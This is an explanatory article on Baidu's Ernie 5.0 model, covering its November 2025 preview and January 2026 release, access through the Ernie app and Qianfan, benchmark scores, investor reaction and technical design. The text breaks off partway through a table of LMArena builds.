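# Ernie 5.0: from preview to official release, and how users and developers could get it

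## What are Ernie 5.0, the Ernie app and Qianfan?

Ernie 5.0 is a large AI model from Baidu, the Chinese internet company best known for its search engine. Baidu built it to take in and produce text, images, audio and video. The company opened a preview on 13 November 2025 and officially released the model on 22 January 2026. Individuals could reach it through the Ernie app, Baidu's chatbot for phones, computers and the web. Developers and companies could reach it through Qianfan, the platform where Baidu's cloud business sells access to its models.

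### The model, the app and the platform

News reports often don't distinguish between these three. On the day of the official release, *Baidu releases latest version of its Ernie chatbot* (Zheng, 2026), in China Daily, reported that Baidu had launched "Ernie Bot (Wenxin Yiyan) 5.0", a chatbot, and then that "the latest model" had 2.4 trillion parameters. The parameters belong to the model, and the chatbot is one of the places where people can use that model. Baidu can switch the chatbot to a different model at any time.

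The Ernie 5.0 model, called 文心 5.0 (Wenxin 5.0) in Chinese, is a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. It has no screen or user accounts, so people can only use it through another product. Ernie stands for "Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration", and Baidu has used the name for its language models since 2019.

The Ernie app, the product most people see, has had several names. In English, Baidu has long called it ERNIE Bot, and still did so in the press release announcing the Ernie 5.0 preview (Baidu, 2025). Its first Chinese name was 文心一言 (Wenxin Yiyan), the equivalent given in the University of Hong Kong's glossary entry *ERNIE Bot 文心一言*. In September 2024, Baidu renamed the phone app 文小言 (Wenxiaoyan) and added more search functions, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Baidu Brings Search Features to ERNIE Bot, Now Known as Wenxiaoyan*. On its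 App Store page, Baidu's *文心*, the name is now just 文心 (Wenxin). It is unclear when that last change happened, but the page advertises the Ernie 5.0 preview as Baidu's newest model, which suggests the winter of 2025–26 at the latest. The app and the model family therefore share a name in Chinese, and readers of Chinese coverage have to tell from context which one the writer means.

Qianfan (千帆, "a thousand sails") belongs to Baidu's cloud computing arm, Baidu AI Cloud. Baidu describes it as a "MaaS" (model as a service) platform. Customers send requests from their own software to models running on Baidu's machines and pay for what they use, without receiving a copy of the model. Qianfan offers other models besides Ernie 5.0. When VentureBeat compared prices at the launch of the preview, it also listed Ernie 4.5 Turbo, an older and much cheaper model.

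In November 2025, VentureBeat's reporter had to select Ernie 5.0 from a drop-down menu on the chatbot's website, so a person who opened the chatbot was not necessarily using that model.

In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Baidu (2026) reported 202 million monthly users in December for a product it calls ERNIE Assistant. It listed this figure directly below the 679 million for the Baidu app, its main search app. Baidu has also built Ernie into the search app, as Cheng describes in *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions*. The search app is a separate download from the Ernie app. In 2024, Analytics India Magazine put the standalone chatbot at just over ten million monthly users. The 202 million are probably largely people who came across the assistant while searching, and the figure doesn't show how many of them used Ernie 5.0.

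### Some terms

Language models process text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words. Qianfan charges by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input. Ernie 5.0 also converts pictures, sound and video into tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one request, including any documents sent with a question. LLM Reference's *ERNIE 5.0*, an entry in a third-party catalogue of models, lists a window of 128,000 tokens, enough for a fair-sized novel in English.

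Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its output. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size, but it overstates the computation many recent models need for an answer, because these models use only some of their parameters for each token. ERNIE 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Baidu's ERNIE Team, 2026) puts the share active for each token below 3%, which is at most about 72 billion. Baidu includes the total and active counts in the names of some smaller models. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking, which Baidu released in September 2025 (Baidu, 2025), has 21 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active.

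A model has open weights when its developer publishes its weights (roughly, its parameters) for others to download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's app or platform, and can usually adapt it too. Two days before the Ernie 5.0 preview, Baidu published the weights of ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, a model for images and text that, according to VentureBeat, runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Baidu did not publish the weights of Ernie 5.0, and LLM Reference still listed them as unreleased in June 2026, so outsiders have to use the model through Baidu.

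For a developer, that means an API (application programming interface), through which a program sends requests to a model and receives its answers. For example, if a shop wants Ernie 5.0 to draft replies to customers, its own software can send each message to Qianfan through the API and put the answer wherever the shop wants it. The staff don't need to open the Ernie app.

A build is one fixed version of a model. Developers keep training and adjusting a model after naming it, so one name can cover several builds that behave differently. Baidu labels each Ernie 5.0 build with four digits that appear to be a date, month first. The November preview included a build called Preview 1022, which VentureBeat described as a variant for text-heavy work, alongside a general preview that balanced text with images, audio and video. Preview-1203 followed in December. In January, Baidu presented ERNIE-5.0-0110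 as the official release.

The suffix matters most when somebody quotes a score, because a test result applies to one build and may not hold for the next. LMArena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, lists builds separately. Pandaily's *Baidu’s ERNIE 5.0 Preview Tops LMSYS Arena, Surpassing GPT-5.2* (2025), which uses an older name for the site, reports that the December build scored 1,451 points. Three weeks later the January build scored 1,460, according to The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0*. Pandaily's headline puts the December build first, which is hard to reconcile with the January table, where the higher score ranked only eighth.

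### What a preview commits a developer to

A preview is a version of a product that a company lets people use before it is ready to commit to supporting it. The company can usually replace the underlying model, limit how many requests each customer sends, or withdraw the product at short notice, so customers who build on it carry the risk. An official release, also called general availability (GA), normally adds a stable name that programs can keep calling, support when something breaks, and a published price. The Stack's *Baidu's 2.4 trillion param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it* used the term for Baidu's January 2026 release of Ernie 5.0.

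These are only customs, and Ernie 5.0 fits them rather badly. The preview already had a price on Qianfan when Baidu announced it, and Baidu offered some support for it. A developer complained in public that the model kept calling tools (outside functions, such as a search) after explicit instructions not to. VentureBeat reported that Baidu's account for developers replied within hours that this was a known bug, that a fix was on the way, and that rewording the prompt might avoid it in the meantime.

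The Decoder found no technical report or detailed documentation with the January release, though customers might expect these of a finished product. The technical report is dated 4 February, almost two weeks after the release. Accounts also differ on whether January brought the first real release of Ernie 5.0. In its results, Baidu told investors that it had released "an updated version of ERNIE 5.0" that month, and so treated the November preview as the first release and the January version as a revision.

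### The Ernie line before 5.0

Ernie first became available to the public as a chatbot. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and at first only invited testers could use it. The demonstration was presented as live but was a recording, and Baidu's shares fell 10% that day. Baidu opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that China approved its first batch of generative AI services that month. Ernie 4.0 followed on 17 October. From 1 November, Baidu charged 59.90 yuan a month for the chatbot with the new model and kept the older version free.

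The charge lasted a little over sixteen months. On 13 February 2025 Baidu promised to make the chatbot free for all users from 1 April, a step that Lim (2025), in *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product*, placed in a price war among Chinese AI companies. On 16 March Baidu released two models, Ernie 4.5 and Ernie X1, and Fortune (2025) reported that it made every tier of the chatbot free immediately instead of waiting until 1 April. Ernie 4.5 was the new general-purpose flagship. X1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. It was Baidu's response to R1, the reasoning model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry that winter. Baidu released faster and cheaper "Turbo" versions of both models in April.

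On 30 June 2025 Baidu publicly released the weights of ten Ernie 4.5 models. This was a change of course, as its co-founder and chief executive, Robin Li, had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). Baidu continued to release the weights of smaller models, including the two with "Thinking" in their names and, in November 2026, Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, but it kept its next flagship closed.

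### Main events, October 2025 to January 2026

- **27 October 2025:** Baidu (2025) announces that it will hold Baidu World, its yearly technology conference, in Beijing on 13 November.
- **11 November 2025:** Baidu releases ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking with open weights.
- **13 November 2025:** Baidu presents Ernie 5.0 at the conference and opens the preview in the Ernie app and on Qianfan.
- **24 December 2025:** Pandaily reports a score of 1,451 points on LMArena for the build Preview-1203.
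- **15 January 2026:** ERNIE-5.0-0110 stands at 1,460 points on LMArena, eighth overall and first among Chinese models.
- **22 January 2026:** Baidu releases Ernie 5.0 officially, in the build ERNIE-5.0-0110.

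## What did Baidu preview in November 2025?

Baidu previewed Ernie 5.0 in at least two versions. ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1022, a text variant, appeared on the ranking site LMArena in early November. On 13 November, Baidu presented Ernie 5.0 at its Baidu World conference as a model for text, images, audio and video, and opened a preview to the public and business customers.

### The 1022 build on LMArena

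A few days before the conference, Baidu's developer account on X, ERNIE for Developers, announced that the 1022 build had joined LMArena's text leaderboard. Aigazine, a technology news site, reported that the build had tied for second place with 1,432 points and that LMArena had marked the result "Preliminary". Aigazine took the label to mean that Baidu was still refining the model. The result was based on only 2,132 votes, with a margin of error of ±13 points, so the ranking could easily change.

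An early trial on LMArena lets a developer see how strangers judge a model before it launches. But this leaderboard covers only written answers, not pictures or speech from the model, so the score doesn't measure the abilities that Baidu later stressed at the conference.

Baidu's Ernie team also promised that the preview would soon open to everyone on the chatbot's website.

### The announcement at Baidu World

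Baidu presented Ernie 5.0 last at the conference in Beijing, after a three-hour demonstration of its other products, according to the Taipei Times. In its press release, Baidu called the model "natively omni-modal", meaning a single model trained on text, images, audio and video together from the start. Baidu said it excelled at understanding mixed media, following instructions, creative writing, factual reasoning, planning multi-step tasks and using tools.

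Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, argued that companies should build AI into every task, because it then becomes a source of productivity instead of a cost. He also said that models were improving so fast that "the speed of technological iteration is the only competitive moat". In the first half of that sentence, Li called AI agents the most significant applications, according to Baidu's press release, but the Taipei Times quoted him as saying that "intelligence itself" was the greatest application.

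On stage, Baidu showed charts comparing Ernie 5.0 with models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. VentureBeat concluded that the preview was at or near the level of the leading Western models, though the Taipei Times noted that it rarely had the highest score.

### Which version did people get?

When Baidu described Ernie 5.0 as omni-modal, it meant the general preview, not the 1022 build, which it had optimised for text. VentureBeat reported that in Baidu's own tests, the 1022 build came close to the best models in English and beat them in Chinese.

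It is unclear whether Baidu trained the two versions separately or gave one model two different final rounds of training. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed Ernie 5.0's training data and methods as undisclosed.

According to Toolnavs' *Wenxin 5.0 unveiled on the Qianfan platform*, Baidu updated Qianfan's list of models on 12 November, the day before the conference, and recommended Ernie 5.0 there as its flagship. Developers could call the model as "ERNIE-5.0-Thinking-Preview" or "ernie-5.0-thinking-latest". Neither name contains the number 1022, although Baidu was still writing about the 1022 build on its Ernie blog at that point. A name ending in "latest" usually points to the newest build, so a company can replace the model without customers having to change their programs.

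There is less evidence about which build chatbot users got. VentureBeat's reporter found the model listed as ERNIE 5.0 in the website's menu but did not say which build answered. The 1022 build is a likely candidate because Baidu had promised to open it on that website. But Baidu's press release announced "the preview of the ERNIE 5.0 model" directly after describing the model's omni-modal abilities, and a reader would naturally take that to mean the general version.

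### Who could use the preview

Baidu opened the preview to the public through the Ernie app and to enterprise users through Qianfan. VentureBeat listed only two ways to access the model, the chatbot's website and the Qianfan API. DeepLearning.AI reported that the website was free and that the model could output up to 64,000 tokens.

Toolnavs, a directory of AI tools that was working from Baidu's documentation, was more cautious about how widely the model was available. It warned that access might vary with a customer's account, region and billing terms, and it had found no policy that made the model free and fully open to everyone. The warning was based on gaps in the documentation, and Toolnavs did not report that Baidu had turned anyone away.

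### What Baidu held back

Baidu did not release the weights of Ernie 5.0, which fits Li's earlier view that proprietary models would come out ahead. The Taipei Times reported that prediction and noted that Baidu began to open its Ernie models only after DeepSeek's success.

Baidu also launched the preview without a technical report; the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* followed nearly three months later. Until then, outsiders had little way to check what "natively omni-modal" meant in practice, though DeepLearning.AI had already reported the model's size.

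Baidu showed charts of its test results at the conference, but VentureBeat reported that it had not published the raw scores or the full details of the tests. DeepLearning.AI noted that Baidu called its results on two audio tests competitive without giving figures. To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know which questions the company used, how it put them to the model and how many attempts it allowed, and charts rarely include any of this. VentureBeat therefore treated the results as Baidu's claims, which still needed independent checks.

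Baidu gave no date for a final version of Ernie 5.0 in its press release and did not explain how it would differ from the preview. Li said only that the company would keep investing in more advanced models. Toolnavs quoted Baidu's Ernie blog as planning to "officially release" the 1022 build "in the near future". That sounds like a promise of the January release, but Aigazine understood Baidu's announcement to mean that the preview itself would soon go public, which happened within days. The official release came ten weeks after the conference.

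### Press and investors

Much of the first coverage stayed close to Baidu's own account. *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips* (Fan, 2025), in China Daily, called the day's announcements "a significant step" for AI innovation. eWeek's *Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 Takes Aim at OpenAI, Google* (2025) presented the model as Baidu's answer to OpenAI, Google and its Chinese rivals DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, but added that Ernie 5.0 had not always come first in the charts.

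DeepLearning.AI was less impressed. It wrote that Ernie 5.0 matched the top models on some visual tasks, but that the long-awaited model appeared to fall short of expectations because it trailed the leaders on rankings such as LMArena. Those leaders included two Chinese models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2-Thinking. This is hard to reconcile with the tied second place that Aigazine reported, unless the 1022 build slipped as more votes came in or DeepLearning.AI meant a different ranking.

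The article also raised a problem with the timing of Baidu's comparison of Ernie 5.0 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 only hours before Baidu's announcement, and Google had moved on to Gemini 3 by the time DeepLearning.AI wrote. Even if Baidu's charts were accurate, they showed Ernie 5.0 level with models its competitors were already replacing.

Baidu's shares were down 1.78% on the Nasdaq, at $126.65, when RTTNews published *Baidu Unveils ERNIE 5.0* on the day of the conference. They fell further in Hong Kong on Friday, 14 November. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Baidu Stock Drops as Its New AI Model Fails to Win Over* put that fall at almost 9.8% and noted that competitors already had models that worked across several media. That figure was the day's low. AllMind's *Baidu Slumps as Latest AI Model Fails to Impress Wary Investors* reported a fall of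 "as much as 9.8%", and Saifutdinova's *'Late to the fair'*, an article for the investment site Oninvest based on Bloomberg's reporting, said the shares had recovered some of the loss by the close. It was still Baidu's steepest fall in seven months.

It is hard to say how much of this was a reaction to Ernie 5.0, because Baidu's financial outlook was also poor. The Taipei Times reported that analysts expected Baidu's revenue for the September quarter to fall by 8%, the biggest drop in almost a decade. Saifutdinova reported that Robert Lee, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the model had impressive capabilities but did not stand out enough from its competitors and was unlikely to change that outlook.

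The wider rally in AI shares was also weakening that week, and Baidu's stock had risen so much that it was still up more than 40% for the year after the drop. Deutsche Bank had started recommending the shares a week earlier, and 23 of the 33 analysts in Saifutdinova's count still rated them a buy.

In an interview with the Chinese press after the launch, Li said it was true to some extent that Baidu had started early but fallen behind. He had asked his staff to discuss why the company "got up early but came to the fair late".

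### The tool-calling fault

The most specific complaint came from a developer who tests AI models and posts on X as Lisan al Gaib. VentureBeat reported that when the developer asked Ernie 5.0 to produce SVG images, it kept calling tools even after the developer explicitly told it not to. A model can produce SVG images without tools by writing code that describes shapes and lines.

The developer wrote, "ERNIE 5.0 benchmarks looked insane until I tested it," and suggested two possible causes of the problem. Baidu might have rewarded tool use too heavily during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, so that the model learned to use tools regardless of its instructions. The problem might instead have come from the chat platform or its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places ahead of each user's message.

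The difference matters to customers because a fault from training is in the model itself, so developers on Qianfan would probably run into it too. A bad system prompt might have affected only people using the chatbot, and Baidu could correct it in an afternoon.

Baidu's developer account replied that the bug was known and that "certain syntax can consistently trigger it". This confirmed that the fault was real and that Baidu had been aware of it before the complaint. The reply did not establish which of the developer's two explanations was right, because particular wording could trigger either kind of fault.

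This was one developer's experience with one kind of task, but it involved two of the six strengths Baidu had just advertised, following instructions and using tools. Baidu did not change its description much in response. In its third-quarter results, published on 18 November, Baidu (2025) again told investors that Ernie 5.0 performed strongly at following instructions.

It is unknown whether Baidu fixed the fault during the preview. VentureBeat reported that Baidu had promised a fix, but not whether it delivered one. DeepLearning.AI, writing after Gemini 3 was released later that month, reported only that Baidu "said it was fixing it".

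## How does Ernie 5.0 work, and what does it take to run?

Ernie 5.0 converts text, images, video and audio into tokens, puts them in one sequence and uses one neural network to predict what comes next. Baidu says the network has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which fewer than 3% are active for any one token. This keeps the computation per token fairly modest, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. Even in a compact number format, it would fill the memory of 30 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

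Most of what outsiders know about the design comes from Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* of 4 February 2026. The report explains the methods in detail but gives few quantities, omitting the number of layers and experts, the exact amount of training data and the number of chips.

### One network instead of several

Many developers build systems that handle several media by training a language model on text and then attaching a separate generator, which turns the model's output into a picture or a voice. Zheng reported that Baidu vice-president Wu Tian called this approach "late fusion" at the January launch and said that most of the industry used it.

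Baidu objects to late fusion for two reasons. The generator attached to the language model has a different training goal, so the two can't easily learn from each other. Adding new types of media to a finished language model can also make it worse at text, a trade-off Baidu calls the "ability seesaw".

Baidu instead trained Ernie 5.0's network on all four media from the start. The network is autoregressive, meaning that it always predicts the next piece of a sequence from everything before it. It uses this same task for both understanding and generation. When a user uploads a photo and asks what it shows, the photo and the question come first and the network predicts a written answer. When the user asks for a picture, the request comes first and the network predicts image tokens.

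Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes Ernie 5.0 as the first trillion-parameter model of its kind in production "among publicly disclosed models". That qualification matters because Baidu's main American competitors disclose very little. The Stack noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not even given parameter counts for their recent closed models. One of them could have built something similar earlier without outsiders knowing.

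Baidu also didn't publish a direct test of its case against late fusion. Such a test would compare two models of the same size trained on the same data, one trained jointly and one with generators added later. This would be extremely expensive at 2.4 trillion parameters, but Baidu tested other parts of the design on a much smaller model and could have done the same here.

### How it predicts text, pictures and sound

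A video frame contains far more information than a word, so predicting everything one token at a time would be very slow. Baidu calls the general task "next-group-of-tokens prediction", and the group differs for each medium.

Ernie 5.0 generates text much as other language models do. The network gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks a token, and the process repeats. Baidu trained the network to predict several tokens ahead, which makes it faster. The company also rebuilt the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, to store many non-Latin characters more compactly.

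The network generates an image from coarse to fine. It first predicts a small grid of tokens that gives a rough version of the whole picture, then adds corrections in progressively larger grids until the picture is complete. Because it predicts all the tokens in a grid at once, it needs far fewer steps than if it predicted them one at a time.

Baidu treats an image as a video with a single frame. For longer videos, the network finishes one frame at every grid size and then moves on to the next. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VideoAR*, a paper from Baidu's Ernie team, set out this method in January. For each grid, their model estimates

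*p*(grid *k* of frame *t* | all grids of frames 1 to *t* − 1, grids 1 to *k* − 1 of frame *t*, the prompt).

Each grid therefore depends on the earlier frames, the coarser grids of the same frame and the user's request. In Ernie 5.0, Baidu limits how many earlier frames the network uses.

An error in an early frame can spread through the rest of the video because the model builds on its own output. To prepare their model for this, Ji and colleagues damaged its training examples. Each visual token is a string of ones and zeros, and they flipped some of these at random, more often in later frames, and trained the model to recover the correct picture. They also hid some earlier frames at random so that the model wouldn't depend too heavily on them. Baidu used both methods to train Ernie 5.0.

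The model in *VideoAR* was separate and much smaller. It produced four-second clips at 384 by 672 pixels, about an eighth of the pixels in a full-HD frame.

Baidu's audio tokeniser cuts a recording into 12.5 slices per second and represents each slice with several codes. The first code mainly captures what a speaker is saying, and the later ones add finer detail such as timbre and intonation. Ernie 5.0 uses one position in its sequence for each slice, so an hour of speech takes up 45,000 positions. If each code had its own position, the same hour would take up 360,000 at eight codes per slice, nearly three times the 128,000-token context window. Baidu hasn't said how many codes it uses.

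To generate speech, the network uses one of its upper layers to predict the first code for a slice of audio. It adds the result to its calculation and predicts the next code in a higher layer. Baidu calls this "next-codec prediction". A decoder then converts the codes into a sound wave. Developers of such a system can control the voice by adding a numerical description of the speaker to the input.

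### The parts outside the main network

The main network generates a low-resolution picture or video, and a second model sharpens it. High-resolution images need so many tokens that they make training inefficient and less stable. The second model is a diffusion model, which turns noisy or degraded images into clean ones in a series of steps. Baidu trained it separately, on pairs of degraded low-resolution pictures or clips and their high-resolution originals.

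This weakens the claim that Ernie 5.0 is a single unified model. In the introduction to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, Baidu criticises other companies' systems for relying on generators with their own, non-autoregressive training goals, but the diffusion model it uses for sharpening is also one of these. Baidu argues that the main network has already determined the content and layout, so the diffusion model only adds fine detail. This is reasonable for a landscape, but less convincing for small lettering or a distant face, where the fine detail is much of the content.

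The network also represents input pictures differently from output pictures. Compressing a picture into output tokens loses information needed to understand it. For input, Baidu therefore skips the last stage of compression and combines the results of two image-processing networks, one better at local detail and the other at overall meaning. Baidu reports that the combination worked better than either network alone, especially on documents and charts.

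Baidu's statement that it trained Ernie 5.0 "from scratch" applies to the main network. It trained the audio tokeniser with help from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, by matching the first code of each slice of audio to Whisper's output. It used existing vision models in a similar way to train the image tokeniser.

### Mixture of experts

Ernie 5.0 is a mixture of experts, which means that many of its layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, or experts. In each of these layers, a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their results, and the router in the next such layer makes a new selection. A conventional network instead uses all the parameters in every layer for every token.

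Ernie 5.0 has one pool of experts for all media, and its routers choose among them from the tokens alone, without a label for the medium. Baidu doesn't assign the experts subjects or media, though it did divide them by medium in at least one earlier model. Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base-PT*, the download page for an Ernie 4.5 model for text and images, lists 64 text experts and 64 vision experts, with eight of each type active at a time. With a shared pool, Baidu doesn't have to guess how many experts each medium needs, which gets harder with four media.

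The experts still specialised during training. Baidu measured which ones were active and found that some handled all four media while others handled mostly one. Text used the experts fairly evenly, while images, video and audio relied on a smaller group. Image understanding shared many experts with video understanding, and image generation shared many with video generation.

But there was relatively little overlap between understanding pictures and generating them. That doesn't fit well with Baidu's argument that the two abilities strengthen each other in a single network. They might still do so through the parts of the network that every token passes through, but Baidu didn't measure this. It also didn't compare the shared pool with separate pools, so its analysis doesn't show that the shared pool works better than the older design.

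Baidu gave Ernie 5.0's size as 2.4 trillion parameters at its launches, but the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* calls it only a "trillion-parameter" model and never gives the exact figure. China Daily (2025) and Caixin Global (2025) reported the 2.4 trillion figure at the November preview, and Zheng reported it again at the official release. Since the number was the same both times, Baidu probably didn't change the size of the network in between.

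The technical report and Wu's remarks at the January launch both give the share of active parameters only as less than 3%. The figure of 72 billion active parameters per token is therefore an upper limit, and the real number could be well below that.

The Ernie 4.5 model with separate experts has 424 billion parameters, of which 47 billion, or 11%, are active. Ernie 5.0 is almost six times as large but uses at most about one and a half times as many parameters per token. As a rule of thumb, a model needs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Ernie 5.0 would need up to 144 billion operations per token, compared with 4.8 trillion if all its parameters were active.

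### How Baidu trained it

Baidu trained the network on trillions of text tokens from web pages, books, scientific publications and computer code, along with images, video and audio paired or mixed with text. It didn't name the specific sources or say what share of the data was text, images, video or audio. Training began with sequences of up to 8,000 tokens and moved on to 32,000 and then 128,000, the length of the model's context window. Baidu also adjusted the weight of each medium's errors so that no medium dominated the training.

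After this stage, Baidu trained the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning, with software scoring the model's attempts. Generating those attempts took more than 90% of the reinforcement learning time. The model answers questions in batches, and a few very long answers can hold up a whole batch while most of the chips sit idle. An earlier method called APRIL moves on once it has enough finished answers and completes the rest later. But short answers usually belong to easy questions, so the training swings between easier and harder material. Baidu's solution, the "unbiased replay buffer", starts on questions from later batches while the long answers finish, but doesn't train on those results until it reaches their batch. For problems the model would otherwise almost always get wrong, Baidu added the beginning of a worked solution to the question and shortened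 this hint as training went on. It trained reasoning, instruction following and agent tasks together in this stage. Baidu didn't publish how it rewarded the use of tools, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the tool-calling fault in the preview.

### Smaller models from the same training run

A company that wants to offer a model in several sizes usually has to train each one separately or compress the largest one afterwards. With Ernie 5.0, Baidu tried to prepare for smaller versions during the original training, a method it calls elastic training. For some of the training examples, it switched off part of the network, so that the remaining parts learned to work without it. It did this in three ways:

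- **Depth:** the network used all its layers 75% of the time and fewer layers 25% of the time.
- **Width:** the routers could choose from all the experts 80% of the time and from a random selection of them 20% of the time.
- **Sparsity:** each token went to the usual number of experts 80% of the time and to fewer of them 20% of the time.

If Baidu made these three choices independently, it trained the complete network only 48% of the time. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* gives the split for depth as 75/25 in its description of the method but as 80/20 in its account of the experiments.

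Cutting width reduces the memory a model needs, because the computer stores fewer experts. Cutting depth also makes the model smaller and removes some of the computation. Cutting sparsity saves only computation, since every expert has to remain available.

Baidu first tested each method on a small model with 3.2 billion parameters, 454 million of them active. The table shows the model's validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text that wasn't in its training data, so lower is better.

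| What Baidu reduced | Normal training, full model | Elastic training, full model | Elastic training, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1.945 | 1.941 | 2.137 with 12 of 16 layers |
| Width | 1.957 | 1.964 | 2.218 with 32 of 64 experts |
| Sparsity | 1.945 | 1.969 | 1.971 with 4 of 8 active experts; 2.003 with 2; 2.175 with 1 |

Elastic training did little harm to the full model, and training with variable depth helped it slightly. Among the reduced models, halving the number of active experts made almost no difference, but removing half of all the experts raised the loss by about 0.25, meaning the model gave the correct next token a probability about 22% lower on average. Baidu calls these differences "minor", but the loss with half the experts removed was higher than when each token used one expert instead of eight.

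Baidu also didn't test the normally trained model with layers or experts removed, so the table doesn't show how much elastic training helped the reduced versions. A normally trained model might also cope well with four active experts instead of eight.

Baidu then applied the method to ERNIE 5.0-Exp, an experimental version of the large model. It tested two reduced versions on seven benchmarks covering logic, programming, tool use and questions about images. The full experimental model averaged 75.55.

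In one version, Baidu used a quarter of the usual number of experts per token, with no further training. The model generated text more than 15% faster, and its average score fell 1.12 points to 74.43. The speedup was less than fourfold because using fewer experts doesn't shorten the other work, such as relating each token to earlier ones and moving data between chips.

For the other version, Baidu cut depth, width and sparsity together, leaving 35.8% of the total parameters and 53.7% of the active ones. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes the result in its introduction as "near-full performance". This version's average score was 75.17, only 0.38 points below the full model's.

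The smaller model lost more than that average on some tests. It lost 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 2.1 points on TAU2, a test of using tools in conversations with customers. Small gains on three tests of image understanding offset about half of these losses in the average. None of the seven tests covered audio or generating images and video, so the effect of the cuts on these abilities is unknown.

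Baidu also trained the smaller model further after the cuts, with the same data and methods it used for the full one. Elastic training provided a good starting point, but Baidu couldn't expect the same scores from only removing two-thirds of the parameters from a finished Ernie 5.0.

If the experimental model was as large as Ernie 5.0, the reduced version had about 860 billion parameters, with at most 39 billion active. These proportions are close to those of Ernie 5.1, a later model which, according to The Decoder, has roughly a third of Ernie 5.0's parameters and about half as many active ones.

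### Memory and chips

Each token uses only a small part of Ernie 5.0, but the next token may need a different part. Fetching experts from slow storage would cause long delays, so an operator has to keep all of them in fast memory. The memory needed therefore depends on all 2.4 trillion parameters, even though the amount of computation depends mainly on the 72 billion or fewer that are active for each token.

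The memory this takes depends on how precisely the computer stores each parameter. During reinforcement learning, Baidu ran the model in FP8, a format that uses one byte per number. The model's 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes at one byte each, or 4.8 terabytes at two bytes each, which is common for published models. Baidu hasn't said which format it uses to serve customers.

Thirty processors with 80 gigabytes each would have exactly 2.4 terabytes of memory, but this would leave no room for users' conversations or intermediate results. Baidu's instructions for the 424-billion-parameter Ernie 4.5 model are a more realistic guide. They show it running on 16 such processors, or about three gigabytes of memory per billion parameters. At the same ratio, Ernie 5.0 would need about 90 processors. It might manage with about 45 if it stored its parameters in one byte each and the older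 model used two. These estimates are rough, but they show that few organisations could run the full model themselves even if Baidu released the weights.

The processors also need fast connections, because the experts are spread over many chips and the data for each token has to travel between them at layer after layer. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* lists this traffic and the shortage of memory as the two main difficulties in training the network. Early in training, memory sometimes ran out because the routers sent too many tokens to the same experts. Baidu's software then moved some of the data out of the chips' memory until there was enough space.

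Baidu didn't say how many chips it used for training, but its description implies at least 768. It divided the layers into 12 groups on separate chips and spread the experts in each group over 64 chips. The real number was probably much higher, since companies normally train several copies of such a network in parallel on different data. Baidu ran the tokenisers on additional machines.

It is also unclear whose chips these were. Baidu designs its own AI chips, called Kunlun. Liu (2025), in *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year*, reported from the November conference that the Kunlun P800 already handled the vast majority of Baidu's inference (running finished models), so Kunlun chips probably generate answers for at least some of Ernie 5.0's users. Shen Dou, the head of Baidu's cloud business, also said that a cluster of 5,000 P800 cards had trained a multimodal model, but Liu didn't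 name the model.

However, Baidu mentions in the technical report that it based part of its memory management on CUDA, the software platform of the American chipmaker Nvidia. This suggests that Baidu used Nvidia chips for at least some of the training. It isn't proof, since Caixin Global reported that Baidu keeps its Kunlun chips compatible with Nvidia's software.

Baidu was also preparing hardware suited to models of this size. At the conference where it previewed Ernie 5.0, it announced two "supernodes", systems that link many chips closely enough to work on one model together. Caixin Global reported that Baidu aimed to have nodes with 512 cards in 2026.

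## What changed between the preview and the official release?

At least six builds of Ernie 5.0 appeared on LMArena between November 2025 and January 2026. The first scored 1,432 points for its written answers, and the official release, ERNIE-5.0-0110, scored 1,460. By LMArena's formula, users would prefer the official release in about 54% of direct comparisons. It is hard to tell what else changed because Baidu doesn't seem to have published a list of changes. It also withheld the raw scores behind its November charts and gave no build number in the tables of test results it published in February.

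### The builds in order

LMArena, now called Arena, keeps a dated record of the models it adds to its rankings. That record, *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), confirms that a build called Preview-1203 joined in December and lists three other builds that got much less attention. The text scores in the table come from Aigazine, Pandaily and The Decoder. The margin of error for the January build comes from AI CERTs' *ERNIE-5.0 cracks global top-10 leaderboard*, a weaker source with a notice that some of its content may be AI-generated.

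| Build | Added to LMArena | Ranking | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview-1022 | 7 November 2025 | Text | 1,432 ± 13 | Tied for second |
| Preview-1120 | 21 November 2025 | Vision | Unknown | Unknown |
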